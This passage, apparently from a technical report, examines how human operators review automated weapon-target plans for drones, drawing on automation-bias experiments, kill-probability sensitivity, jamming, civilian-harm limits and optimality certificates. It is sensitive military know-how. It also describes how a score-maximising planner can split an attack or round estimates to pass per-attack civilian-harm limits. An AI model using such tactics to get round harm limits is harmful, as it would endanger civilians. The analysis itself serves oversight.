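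In the sketching version, pilots drew a route by clicking on navigation points, and the program calculated fuel, altitude and arrival time. The on-request version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had the same tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. The program treated the weather forecast as certain, which did no harm in three cases but led to a poor suggestion in Case 3, a summer flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The shortest route without turbulence or rain ran east, between two severe thunderstorms that could have grown and merged. A route further west was better, and the program would suggest one if the pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain.

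| Pilots out of 10 who | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| took the program's route in Case 1 (a reasonable route) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| missed the faster northern route in Case 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| took the poor eastern route in Case 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots who drew their own routes avoided the eastern one, compared with six of the ten who saw it first. With groups this small, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30 per cent of the time even if the version made no difference, so this result is only suggestive. The differences in Cases 1 and 2 are statistically significant. The pilots also thought aloud as they worked, which gives a good picture of how the suggestion affected them.

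### Finding a better route and rejecting it

In Case 3, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of those who sketched and three of those who could ask for a suggestion. A failure to look for alternatives therefore doesn't seem to explain why pilots accepted the suggestion.

Several pilots with the automatic version plotted the western route but rejected it because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They returned to the eastern route, apparently without considering that the storms beside it might not follow the forecast.

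Psychologists call this strategy *elimination by aspects*. A person drops an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing its other merits. People also do this without a computer. The only sketching pilot who chose the eastern route picked one waypoint at a time, moving away from whichever storm was nearest, and never compared complete routes. But a suggestion on the screen gives people something to fall back on after they reject their own idea.

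Two of the pilots who chose the eastern route, one using the sketching version and one using the automatic version, said in the debriefing that the western route was better. They had the experience and the weather data to judge the routes correctly but still chose the wrong one.

An operator reviewing Plan 1 in the four-drone example could make the same mistake. The operator might try Plan 2, see that target A is less likely to be destroyed, and go back to Plan 1 without looking at target B.

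### What changes when the suggestion comes first

The suggestion had its clearest effect in Case 1, where the program's advice was reasonable. The suggested route passed close to the northern edge of a line of thunderstorms. Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion, 18 took it, and none of the 20 worked out a route on the other side of the storms. Six of the ten sketching pilots chose a route further north, which left more room for error in the forecast.

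Layton and colleagues trace this difference to a single waypoint. Pilots who drew their own route had to decide which way to turn there, so they zoomed in and saw how close the direct leg came to the forecast storm, which made them ask what would happen if the storm moved. The other pilots saw a finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed to clear the weather easily. They could open the same displays but had no reason to look closely at that part of the map.

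For this reason, Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. They also admit that they had not foreseen the effect in Case 1, because they had not thought enough about the forecast's uncertainty themselves.

A later version of the experiment included 27 flight dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) report on them together with the 30 pilots in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They conclude that a suggestion shown early in a person's evaluation can significantly affect how that person assesses the situation and weighs the alternatives.

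Hiding the suggestion can also lead to worse routes. In Case 2, four sketching pilots flew south into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 per cent more fuel than going north. Three sketching pilots never opened the wind map. In Case 3, one sketching pilot flew around the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. Sketching would be much harder with 20 drones and 10 targets, so an operator can't simply draw up a plan first and look at the planner's answer afterwards.

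The two effects can be compared with a rough calculation. Suppose Case 2 is typical of the times when the planner is right, and Case 3 of the times when it is wrong. Showing the suggestion first then prevents four poor choices in ten when the planner is right, and adds three in ten when it is wrong. If a poor choice of the kind in Case 3 does k times as much harm as one in Case 2, showing the suggestion first does more harm than good when the planner is wrong in more than

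4 / (4 + 3k)

of cases. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the limit is 57 per cent, so the suggestion is well worth showing. If the planner's mistakes are 10 times as harmful, the limit is 12 per cent, and if they are 100 times as harmful, it is 1.3 per cent. The inputs come from groups of ten pilots, so these limits are very approximate. But hitting the wrong target is far more than 10 times as bad as arriving eight minutes late, so even a planner that is rarely wrong could do net harm if people see its plan first and have no good way of checking it.

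### Too little time to notice

The pilots had about an hour and a half for their four cases, but someone supervising armed drones has much less time for each decision. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) had 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones with 19 targets to destroy in 30 minutes. Everyone flew two missions, one with 7 unexpected changes and one with 13.

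Three people used each of four versions of the software. The manual version listed the schedule in a table, and the passive version drew it as a coloured timeline. The active version also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended postponing particular strikes. The last version used *management by exception*, meaning the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator stopped it. The operator had up to 30 seconds to do so.

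The initial plan was sound, but the orders changed during the mission. When headquarters removed a target from the list, the operator received a red message and heard an alert. The strike stayed in the drone's schedule until the operator cancelled it. Under management by exception, the drone would attack the removed target if the operator missed the message and did nothing.

The participants destroyed eight such targets. Each participant had nominally five opportunities to make this mistake, three of them in the busier mission, so the overall error rate was about 13 per cent. Seven of the eight errors came in the busier mission, where the rate was about 19 per cent, compared with 4 per cent in the quieter one, a statistically significant difference.

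The differences between the four versions were far from statistically significant. Although management by exception scored best on several other measures, the study's summary singles it out for destroying more "friendly" targets, which were ones that headquarters had taken off the list. But people using the manual version, who fired every weapon themselves, made this mistake most often. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the manual group was absorbed in a fixed routine for scanning the table, and that the management-by-exception group had become complacent. Both explanations are plausible, but with three people in each group the experiment can't show which version is safer.

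The message on the screen gave the participants the information they needed to avoid these errors. Mitchell and colleagues also recorded how long the drones waited for attention, and why, which helps to explain what the participants missed. In the quieter mission, 63 per cent of the waiting time arose because the operator hadn't realised that a drone needed anything, and in the busier mission it was 72 per cent. Waiting while the operator finished with another drone accounted for only 5 and 11 per cent, respectively.

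The displays contributed to this. Many people with the passive and active versions scheduled their work almost entirely from the timeline and rarely looked at the map. Some tried to fire when the timeline showed a strike was due and found the drone circling over the wrong target.

### Recommendations that solve one problem and cause another

The active version, the only one that gave recommendations, did worst in the busier mission. It recommended delays that would always relieve the busy period in question but would sometimes create another one later. Participants rarely considered how a delay would affect the rest of the schedule.

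They also spent too long trying to get the delays. Headquarters, which the experimenters simulated, approved a request made t seconds before the deadline with probability

1 − e^(−t/450).

A request made five minutes ahead succeeded about 49 per cent of the time, and one made a minute ahead about 12 per cent. Participants didn't know the formula but had been told that early requests were more likely to succeed. They still often kept asking until the last moment while other drones waited.

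Each recommendation was correct about the conflict it addressed. The harm appeared several minutes later and elsewhere in the schedule, where a busy operator was unlikely to look. Plan 1 has a similar flaw, since it gains on target A but loses more on target B.

### People who know that the software makes mistakes

One experiment with air traffic controllers suggests that it isn't enough to warn operators that the planner is sometimes wrong. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave controllers software that helped to detect conflicts between aircraft. Controllers found conflicts better and sooner with reliable software than by hand, but their performance fell significantly when the software was imperfect.

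The controllers felt more confident about working without the software when it was imperfect, so they had probably noticed its mistakes. They still performed worse with it. Results were also marginally worse when the software missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, possibly because a missed conflict gives the controller nothing to check.

### Showing reasons and confidence

Software could also explain its recommendation, so that the operator can judge the reasoning as well as the result. The experimenters gave the pilots with the automatic version a simple explanation, telling them that the suggested route was based on avoiding all turbulence and precipitation.

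In Case 3, that explanation matched the forecast. A pilot who checked it would have found no turbulence or rain along the eastern route and trusted the suggestion more. But the explanation left out the assumption that made the route dangerous, which was that the storms would behave exactly as forecast.

The rationale for Plan 1, that the strongest drone should go to the most valuable target, is just as easy to confirm and just as incomplete. An explanation is more likely to expose a fault if it states what the planner assumed or gave up. For Plan 1, it could include a line such as "moving D1 to B would lower the chance of destroying A by 18 points and raise the chance of destroying B by 56 points". These are the effects of moving D1 alone, and they would prompt the operator to ask whether another drone could make up the 18 points lost at A.

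The value of an explanation probably also depends on what else the operator knows. For this reason, Wright, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory varied both the information operators had and how much of its reasoning the software revealed.

A confidence figure has a similar weakness, because a planner can only report the uncertainty that its designers built into it. The flight planner had no way to represent doubt about the weather, so a confidence figure from its own model would have been as high for the eastern route as for a safe one. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, expect the model behind any such program to be incomplete for a complex real-world task.

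### Why an impossible plan is easier to reject

An operator can reject an impossible plan without knowing a better one, because the plan conflicts with a fact. For example, D3 cannot strike at minute 27 if it has only 25 minutes of battery. In the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment, software chose an infrared sensor for a cloudy day. That mistake is harder to catch, but the operator still needs to know only one fact about the sensor.

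A plan that is merely poor doesn't conflict with any single fact, so to recognize that it is poor, the operator has to find a better one, which is the task the planner was supposed to take over. An operator who rejects the plan without an alternative also has no plan to carry out.

Operators also learn less from experience when a plan is poor than when it is impossible to carry out. If a drone runs out of battery on the way, everyone learns that the plan was wrong. If Plan 1 destroys A and C but misses B, the result looks like ordinary bad luck, because nobody sees what Plan 2 would have done. An operator could approve such plans for months and come to trust the planner more.

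People may also disagree about whether a plan is poor. In Case 4 of the flight-planning experiment, a northern route was three minutes faster than a southern one and used about 2 per cent less fuel, but the storm was moving slowly towards it. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route for safety. Layton and colleagues regard this as a difference in preferences, with no objectively right answer. An experiment that counted every rejected suggestion as a detected error would overstate how well people catch mistakes.

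The published DASH figures don't establish how well people catch mistakes either, because they don't include how many of the invalid plans the battle managers noticed before anyone pointed them out.

### When the operator knows something the planner doesn't

Supporters of human review can reply that an operator's job is to contribute knowledge the planner lacks, as the best reviewers in the OPS-USERS experiment did, and that this doesn't require calculating better than the planner.

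Layton's pilots knew how quickly summer storms in Texas can change, which the program didn't take into account. Most of them avoided the eastern route, with or without a suggestion. But of the ten who saw the suggestion first, four accepted it, so having this knowledge didn't guarantee that they would use it. The pilots who sketched routes in Case 1 used theirs because drawing the route made them look at the place where it mattered.

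The closest test with military aircrew only partly supports the reply. Strenzke (2019), *Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution*, describes a planner for joint missions by crewed helicopters and drones. The planner is *mixed-initiative*, meaning that either the crew or the software can start changing the plan or carrying it out. Eight German Army aviators flew simulated missions with and without the planner, and rated its advice and solutions as more useful than hindering.

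Strenzke relies mainly on these ratings because eight people are too few for firm statistics. The ratings are good evidence that aircrew would accept such a planner but poor evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because people can like software that misleads them. One of Layton's pilots praised the flight planner with the words "It's like delegating responsibility." A better test would give aircrew a plan with a fault they could find only by using information the planner lacked, and count how many found it.

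Layton and colleagues propose a compromise between showing one suggestion and showing none. The program would work out the best route on each side of the storm and leave the choice to the pilot, who would have to look at the weather to decide. They warn that people might consider only the routes shown and miss a better one.

For the four drones, the equivalent would be to show Plan 1, the best plan that sends D1 to A, beside Plan 2, the best plan that sends D1 to B. The operator would still have to decide whether the planner's target values are right, but would no longer have to think of Plan 2 without help.

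## Faults in the planner's inputs and goals

An operator comparing two plans can choose well only if the inputs to both are right. The planner takes the kill probabilities, target values and rules as given. If one of these is wrong, the planner still returns a feasible plan with a good score, and recalculating the score from the same inputs gives the same result.

### One wrong kill probability

In the four-drone example, D2 has a kill probability of 0.8 against target A. Suppose the true figure is p. D2 attacks A in both plans, but with a different partner. Plan 2 pairs it with D3, which fails half the time, so the score is

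100 × (1 − 0.5 × (1 − p)) + 48 + 24 = 122 + 50p.

Plan 1 pairs it with D1, which fails one time in ten:

100 × (1 − 0.1 × (1 − p)) + 18 + 24 = 132 + 10p.

The two plans score equally at p = 0.25, and Plan 2 is better if D2's probability of destroying A is higher than that. The estimate of that probability can be up to three times too high before Plan 2 stops being the better of the two, but a smaller error is enough to make another of the 81 plans the best.

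| D2's true kill probability on A | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Best of all 81 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 133 | 127 | 136.2 (D1 on A, D2 and D3 on B, D4 on C) |
| 0.25 | 134.5 | 134.5 | 136.2 (the same plan) |
| 0.50 | 137 | 147 | 147 (Plan 2) |
| 0.80 | 140 | 162 | 162 (Plan 2) |
| 0.95 | 141.5 | 169.5 | 175 (D2 on A, D1 on B, D3 and D4 on C) |

Plan 2 is best only while p is between 0.284 and 0.84. If the estimate of p is 0.05 too low, Plan 2 is no longer optimal, but it loses half a point out of 165. Knowing how many points a plan would lose if an estimate were wrong is more useful than knowing whether the plan would still be optimal.

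An estimate three times too high is plausible, since the effectiveness of some weapons in Ukraine has fallen by more than a factor of three within months. Kyiv Post, citing the New York Times, reported that 55 per cent of Excalibur shells, which steer by GPS, hit their targets in January 2023 and only 6 per cent in August. Ukrainian assessors blamed Russian jamming, according to The Washington Post, but cautioned that troops fired far fewer shells in the later months and that many went unobserved. If D2's kill probability fell in the same proportion, to about 0.09, Plan 2 would score 126 and Plan 1 would score 133.

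Jamming also affects some weapons much more than others, so a table that ranked two weapons correctly in January could rank them wrongly by summer. Nearly 90 per cent of the GBU-39 bombs that Ukrainian aircraft dropped hit their targets.

An error that affects every drone equally can also change which plan is best. Doubling all the target values has no such effect, but scaling all the kill probabilities can. Plan 2 is still best if every probability in the example is halved, but if each is about a ninth as large, as with Excalibur, the best plan sends all four drones to A. Drones that usually miss seldom duplicate each other's hits, so there is little reason to spread them out.

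Even a recent measurement can be doubtful. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (2025), quoting the Financial Times, gives Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles as 37 per cent in August 2025 and 6 per cent in September. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, put the August rate at about 44 per cent. Whoever fills in the planner's table must choose a source and a month, and the finished plan does not show which they chose.

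### Errors that average out and still mislead

Even if the estimates are too low as often as they are too high, the planner's score is likely to be too high, because the planner picks the plan that looks best, and overestimates make a plan look better. Smith and Winkler proved this for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their example, which the online reference entry *Optimizer's curse* repeats, three options are all truly worth zero, and the estimates of their values have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a person who takes that option should expect it to be worth 0.85 less than estimated.

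A planner tends to favor drones whose kill probabilities have been overestimated. If ten drones each have a true kill probability of 0.5, and the estimates are off by about 0.1 in either direction, the highest estimate will be about 0.65. The planner will tend to assign that drone to the most valuable target. The operator can't see this error in one plan, but someone who compares predicted and actual kills over a hundred strikes can.

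### A target value the commander would not endorse

Tests and combat can show that a kill probability is wrong, but the result of an attack can't refute a target value, because the value is a judgement. Somebody chose the example's values of 100, 60 and 40, perhaps weeks earlier, and the list of pairings doesn't show who chose them or why.

If A is worth V and the values of B and C are unchanged, Plan 1 scores 0.98V + 42 and Plan 2 scores 0.9V + 72, so Plan 2 scores higher when V is below 375. Plan 2 is the best of all 81 plans for any value of A between 80 and 375. A commander who is unsure whether A is worth 90 or 300 will therefore get the same plan either way and doesn't need to decide.

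An operator can also treat the limit of 375 as a question about outcomes. At the limit, the 8 percentage points that Plan 1 gains on A balance the 50 it loses on B, since 0.08 × 375 = 0.5 × 60. Someone who can't say whether A is worth 300 or 400 may know at once whether they would give up 50 points on B to gain 8 on A. Clare describes research by Hanson and colleagues that supports asking in this way, in which operators who worked with an algorithm to schedule several drones thought less about numerical optimization than about what they wanted to achieve.

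### A requirement that nobody entered

In the earlier four-drone example, requiring at least a 95 per cent chance of destroying A rules out Plan 2 and makes Plan 1 the best plan. If nobody enters that requirement, the planner returns Plan 2 and correctly reports that it is optimal for the problem it received.

An operator who sees Plan 1 cannot tell from its pairings why the planner chose it. The planner may have used a greedy search that missed 22 points, obeyed the 95 per cent requirement, or used a value above 375 for A, and the pairings would be the same in each case. The operator should reject the plan if the search was poor, accept it if the commander set the requirement, and consult the commander if the value is unusually high.

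Meeting the requirement also depends on D2's kill probability, since Plan 1 reaches 95 per cent only if D2 destroys A at least half the time. An operator can check range by comparing measured distances, but a check on kill probability is only as accurate as the estimate it uses.

### How operators noticed a mismatch

Clare's thesis includes a case in which the planner couldn't represent an order. He writes that planners like the one he tested account for only the measurable quantities their designers thought critical. He also cites Howe and colleagues, who worked on scheduling for Air Force satellites and argued that a person's whole objective function is difficult to write down in advance, partly because people's judgements are probably not linear. The 95 per cent requirement is an example of a nonlinear judgement, because going from 90 to 95 per cent matters far more to the commander than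 going from 40 to 45.

In one of the two missions, the operators had orders not to destroy any hostile target for the first ten minutes. The version of OPS-USERS with a fixed objective function could not be adjusted to follow this order and kept scheduling strikes. All ten operators who used it had to refuse at least one strike, and nine refused two or more. Operators using the two adjustable versions refused only one strike in total across all their missions.

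No operator with the fixed version broke the order, so people caught this mismatch every time. The software asked for permission before each strike, and each request plainly contradicted an order the operator had just read. A wrong target value produces no such contradiction, and an operator who approves a whole plan before launch gets no request for each strike.

Operators could refuse a strike only by pressing a button that relabelled the hostile target as "unknown". Many didn't change the label back after the orders allowed strikes, which Clare blames on the design and the training. The operators had entered false data to work around a missing rule, and that data then led to faulty plans.

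Less obvious mismatches led only to suspicion. Three of the 20 people with an adjustable version remarked that the planner seemed to favour some goals, although they had been told that all selected goals counted equally. Clare suggests that a flaw in the algorithm or its design was the cause. Another possible reason is that the planner measured several goals as shares of what was available. If it used plain shares, destroying one of two hostile targets would count as much as completing five of ten search tasks, so single tasks would differ in value even though the goals had equal weights.

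Operators' disagreement with a plan is also an unreliable sign of a mismatch. Just over half of the participants wanted to assign vehicles themselves because they disagreed with an assignment, but Clare thinks the planner may have accounted for factors they missed, such as a vehicle that would soon need fuel.

### Working back from a plan to the values behind it

An operator who can't see the target values can sometimes infer them. *Inverse optimization* looks for an objective function that would make a given decision optimal. In *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015), the observer knows the constraints and watches a series of decisions. *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (2025) defines the *inverse-feasible set*, which contains every choice of values under which the observed decision is optimal.

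In the example, if the kill probabilities and the values of B and C are known, Plan 2 is optimal when A is worth between 80 and 375, and Plan 1 when A is worth between 375 and 1,800. The screen could therefore show an operator that Plan 1 makes sense only if A is worth more than six times as much as B. A commander who thinks A is worth twice as much as B would then know something is wrong.

A single plan can be consistent with a wide range of values for A, and a second plan can narrow that range. Suppose D4 is grounded the next day and the same planner, with the same values, sends D2 to A, D1 to B and D3 to C. This plan is best only if A is worth less than 200. If the first plan was Plan 2, A must be worth between 80 and 200.

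The inference fails if the planner didn't find the best plan or followed a rule the observer doesn't know about. A greedy planner that uses 100 for A returns Plan 1, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it uses at least 375. The result is a good reason to ask questions but doesn't identify the fault. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) applies the method to people who plan factory production, and *Inverse Optimization* (2021) surveys literature that includes work on assignment problems. Nobody appears to have published a version for planners that assign weapons.

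### Several drones lost to one cause

Jamming breaks the planner's assumption that drones fail independently. The Washington Post reports that Russian jamming signals spread upwards from the ground in a cone, putting every guided weapon that flies through it at risk. A Ukrainian battalion commander told the newspaper that he had watched through a reconnaissance drone as every rocket in one strike missed.

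Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a jammer near A stops every drone sent there, and that the kill probabilities in the table already include this risk. D1 destroys A 90 per cent of the time, so it must always succeed when the jammer is off, and sending D2 as well adds nothing. The chance of destroying A under Plan 1 is therefore 90 per cent instead of 98, and the plan's score falls from 140 to 132. Plan 2's score falls from 162 to 157.6. The planner's scores for both plans are too high even though each kill probability in the table is right. No plan can reach 95 per cent on A, but the planner would report that Plan 1 does.

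If the jammer covers all three targets, Plan 2 still scores 157.6, because B and C each have only one drone. But the chance that all three targets survive rises from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. An operator who looked only at the score would hardly notice this increase.

Missile defence in Ukraine shows that interceptions can be far from independent. RUSI's *Iskander*, a 2025 analysis from a London defence think tank, counts 179 Russian ballistic missiles in 50 attacks between June and the end of September. Ukraine intercepted 67 of them, or 37 per cent. If each missile had independently had a 37 per cent chance of being intercepted and the attacks had been about equal in size, Ukraine would have intercepted nothing in about one attack in five. Even if nearly all the attacks had consisted of a single missile, the share of attacks with no interceptions would have been about 63 per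 cent. The actual share was 72 per cent, and Ukraine made 52 of its 67 interceptions in just six engagements. Part of this pattern probably comes from averaging defended and undefended places, since some of the attacks likely hit places with no Patriot battery nearby, but that is still a reason not to give a planner the average interception rate.

Critics of American missile defence have raised the same problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 8* (2016) notes that a kill probability depends on the version of the interceptor and the conditions of the shot, and that several interceptors may share a source of error. The group's *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* claims that extra interceptors help only if their kill probabilities are independent. That is a little too strong, since in the jammer example D3 still raises the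 chance of destroying A from 80 to 85.6 per cent, though the planner expects 90.

A planner can allow for a common cause if someone gives it a separate number. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, treats the detection and tracking of a warhead separately from each interceptor's kill probability. For the jammer, the chance of destroying A becomes

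(1 − q) × (1 − product over drones sent to A of (1 − r_i)),

where q is the chance of jamming and r_i is drone i's kill probability without it. Somebody still has to estimate q and decide which drones the jammer would affect.

### Harm that is small in each attack

Limits on civilian harm can apply to each attack or to the total across attacks. According to a Reuters report in Dawn on a New York Times investigation, the Israeli military allowed mid-ranking officers after 7 October 2023 to order strikes that each risked up to 20 civilians. Ynet reports that an order of 8 October also set a total limit of 500 civilians a day, which the military reportedly removed two days later. The military acknowledged to the New York Times that its rules had changed but said its methods had consistently been lawful, GMA Network reported.

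A planner checks a per-attack limit separately in each row of the plan. If each attack puts 20 civilians at risk, 25 attacks reach a daily total of 500. Without a daily limit, 200 such attacks would put 4,000 people at risk, and every row would still pass its check.

A planner can also get around a per-attack limit without anyone intending it. An attack on a large depot that risks killing 30 civilians breaks a limit of 20, but two attacks on its two halves, each risking 15, do not. A planner that searches for the highest score will split the attack whenever that raises its score. Rounding can hide harm too. If the software rounds each estimate to a whole number, 50 attacks that are each expected to kill 0.4 civilians will show a total of 0 expected deaths instead of 20.

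Adding up the risk to civilians within each plan is still not enough if the operator approves several plans a day. Ten plans that each risk 60 civilians each stay under a daily limit of 500, but together they risk 600. Someone has to keep a running total across plans. Engineers could instead subtract a penalty for expected civilian harm from the score, so that every small risk counts. The size of the penalty is then another judgement that the operator can't see in the plan.

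### What staff can review before the mission

Much of this can be settled in advance, when there is time. The table separates it from what can only come up after launch.

| Possible fault | Before the mission | Only during the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Kill probability | Compare past estimates with results, and calculate how wrong each estimate can be | New jamming, bad weather, a stronger defence |
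| Target value | Ask the commander about trade-offs, such as 8 points on A against 50 on B | A target becomes more or less urgent |
| Missing requirement | Compare the orders with the planner's list of rules | New orders |
| Common cause of losses | List the drones that share a route, radio link or guidance system | Where the jammers are |
| Civilian harm | Set limits for each attack and for the total | The running total, and people who move into the area |

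Operators had less time to plan during a changing mission than before one. In the study by Forest and colleagues that Clare describes, planning a mission before it began could take up to 15 minutes. In Clare's own study, the mission changed as it ran, and new orders arrived every five minutes while the operator was also identifying targets and answering messages.

Sensitivity calculations done beforehand can speed up later decisions. If staff know that Plan 2 stops being the best when D2's kill probability on A drops below 0.284, they can tell the operator to have the plan recalculated if drones of that type start to miss. Two misses in a row would happen about 4 per cent of the time at a kill probability of 0.8 and 51 per cent of the time at 0.284. They are therefore strong evidence against the estimate of 0.8, unless the same jammer caused both.

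## Bounds, proofs and second solvers

Even when all the inputs are right, the operator doesn't know whether a better plan exists. A planner can settle this by issuing a *certificate*, extra data that lets someone confirm an answer without solving the problem again.

### A certificate worked in full

Suppose drones D1, D2 and D3 must each attack a different target, A, B or C, and the best plan has the fewest total flight minutes. D1 needs 4 minutes to reach A, 5 to reach B and 9 to reach C. D2 needs 5, 9 and 8, and D3 needs 8, 7 and 6.

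Pairing the closest drone and target first sends D1 to A and D3 to C, leaving D2 with the nine-minute flight to B, for a total of 19 minutes. The planner proposes D1 to B, D2 to A and D3 to C, which takes 5 + 5 + 6 = 16 minutes, and reports that no plan takes less. To support this, it assigns a value, in minutes, to every drone and every target. In each cell of the table, the number on the left is the sum of the drone's and target's values, and the number on the right is the flight time.

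| | A (price 0) | B (price 1) | C (price 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 (price 4) | 4 ≤ 4 | 5 ≤ 5 | 4 ≤ 9 |
| D2 (price 5) | 5 ≤ 5 | 6 ≤ 9 | 5 ≤ 8 |
| D3 (price 6) | 6 ≤ 8 | 7 ≤ 7 | 6 ≤ 6 |

To check the claim, the operator confirms that the left number never exceeds the right one, then adds up the six prices, which total 16. Every plan uses each drone and each target once, so the prices in its three pairings also total 16. Each flight takes at least as long as the sum of the two prices in its pairing, so the flights in any plan must total at least 16 minutes.

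The operator doesn't have to look at the other five plans or know how the planner found the prices. A bug in the planner also can't make a false claim pass the check. To certify the 19-minute plan, the planner would need prices that sum to 19, but because a 16-minute plan exists, any such prices break the rule in at least one cell.

For 20 drones and 20 targets, the check takes 400 comparisons and one sum. Common methods for this problem already compute the prices while they search, so producing the certificate takes almost no extra computation. The operator only has to trust the table of flight times and a few lines of checking code.

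Computer scientists call a program that issues such evidence a *certifying algorithm*. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates the idea with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the program returns 6 along with the numbers −1 and 3, which satisfy −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide that sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. The only other check is that 6 divides both numbers.

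The software library LEDA adopted this design around 1995. According to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019), nobody found an error in its graph algorithms in several years of heavy use, and the checkers would most likely have exposed any. A checker can contain bugs too, so the 2013 framework uses theorem-proving software to prove that the checkers are correct. This is practical because a checker is much shorter than the program it checks.

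### Prices for drones that share a target

Prices can also work when several drones attack the same target, but the check is longer because it covers every possible group of drones on every target. For each group and target, the drones' prices plus the target's price must be at least the points the group would score there.

In the four-drone example, suitable prices are 16 for D1, 8 for D2, 8 for D3, 10 for D4, 74 for A, 32 for B and 14 for C. D1 and D2 together would score 98 on A, and their prices plus A's come to 16 + 8 + 74 = 98. D3 and D4 would score 32 on C, and their prices plus C's also come to 32. For all 45 combinations of a group and a target, the prices total at least the score. All seven prices sum to 162, which is Plan 2's score, so no plan can score more than Plan 2.

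With 20 drones and 10 targets, there are more than ten million combinations of a drone group and a target, which a computer can still check. Each additional drone doubles the number, so 40 drones and 10 targets give about 10^13. A solver can avoid trying every group by searching for one that breaks the rule, but then the operator has to trust that search.

In some problems, no prices that satisfy the rule add up to the best score. Any such prices also limit the scores of impossible plans that split a drone between two targets, and sometimes such a plan outscores every real one. This fits with the earlier point that it is unlikely that every optimal plan has a short proof. For large weapon-target problems, a planner can therefore usually offer only a *bound*, a proven limit that no plan can exceed but that perhaps no plan reaches.

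### Reading an optimality gap

The quickest bound applies the estimate from the branch-and-bound example to all four drones at once, treating every drone as equal to the best one. The first drone on A adds 90 points and the second adds 9. On B the gains are 48 and 9.6, and on C they are 24 and 9.6. The four largest gains add up to 171.6, so no plan scores more than that. An operator could check this with a calculator.

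The *optimality gap* is the distance between a plan's score and the bound. It is 9.6 points for Plan 2, even though that is the best plan, and 31.6 points for Plan 1, which scores 22 points less. The gap is the most that a plan can fall short of the best one, so a large gap may mean that the plan is poor or only that the bound is loose.

Planners usually show the gap as a percentage, which depends on whether they count the value destroyed or the value that survives. As a share of the most value any plan could destroy, Plan 2's gap is 9.6 / 171.6, or about 6 per cent. If the planner counts surviving value, 38 points survive Plan 2 and the bound is 28.4, so the gap is 9.6 / 38, or about 25 per cent. Two systems could therefore show an operator gaps of 6% and 25% for the same plan and the same bound.

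The gap also determines when the search stops. *A fast approximate column-and-constraint generation method for two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2025) describes how solvers keep both the best plan found so far and a bound on the best possible one, and how the user can set a target gap. Solvers often finish with a smaller gap than the target, but with the quick bound and a target of 20 per cent of the value destroyed, a planner could stop at Plan 1, whose gap is 18 per cent. Whoever chose the target would then have decided how poor a plan the operator might receive.

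### How tight the bounds are

Ahuja and colleagues compared several ways of computing a bound. The quickest is the best-drone method above. Another is a network-flow calculation that uses each weapon's real kill probability. It overestimates what a weapon adds as the second or third on a target, because it assumes the weapons before it were the weakest available.

The third takes logarithms, which turn the product of failure probabilities into a sum. A target's surviving value then follows a smooth curve, which the method replaces with straight lines that touch it from below. These lines never overestimate what survives, so they give a valid lower bound, and standard software can handle them. The table shows how far each bound fell short of the true optimum, as a percentage of the best plan's surviving value.

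| Weapons and targets | Best-weapon method | Network flow | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 6.40% | 1.32% | 0.25% |
| 20 and 40 | 1.57% | 0.00% | 0.04% |
| 40 and 40 | 3.05% | 1.63% | 0.11% |
| 40 and 10 | 46.89% | 42.41% | 2.12% |

For these four sizes, on a computer from 2003, the best-weapon method took less than a thousandth of a second and the straight-line method up to 0.7 seconds. The large percentage gaps in the last row represent little target value. With four weapons per target and kill probabilities of at least 0.6, less than 3 per cent of the total value survives, and the 47 per cent gap is relative to that small amount.

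The test problems may also have been easier than those in a real battle. Real data are classified, so Ahuja and colleagues drew the kill probabilities at random between 0.60 and 0.90. The best-weapon method is most accurate when weapons are similar, and less accurate when they differ as much as D1 and D2 do against B.

Proving that a plan is optimal can take far longer than finding it. For 80 weapons and 80 targets, the heuristic of Ahuja and colleagues found a plan within 0.0003 per cent of the optimum in 0.16 seconds. Their exact method needed 58,477 seconds, or more than 16 hours, to prove which plan was best. Newer solvers are far faster, but the same pattern appears in recent work on related problems. In *An Exact Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for a Truck-as-Hub Vehicle Routing Problem with Drones* (2026), a general-purpose solver and a specialised one found very similar plans for medium-sized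 problems. The specialised solver proved all of its plans optimal, while the general-purpose solver's bounds stayed much weaker. An operator who saw only those weaker bounds would have doubted good plans.

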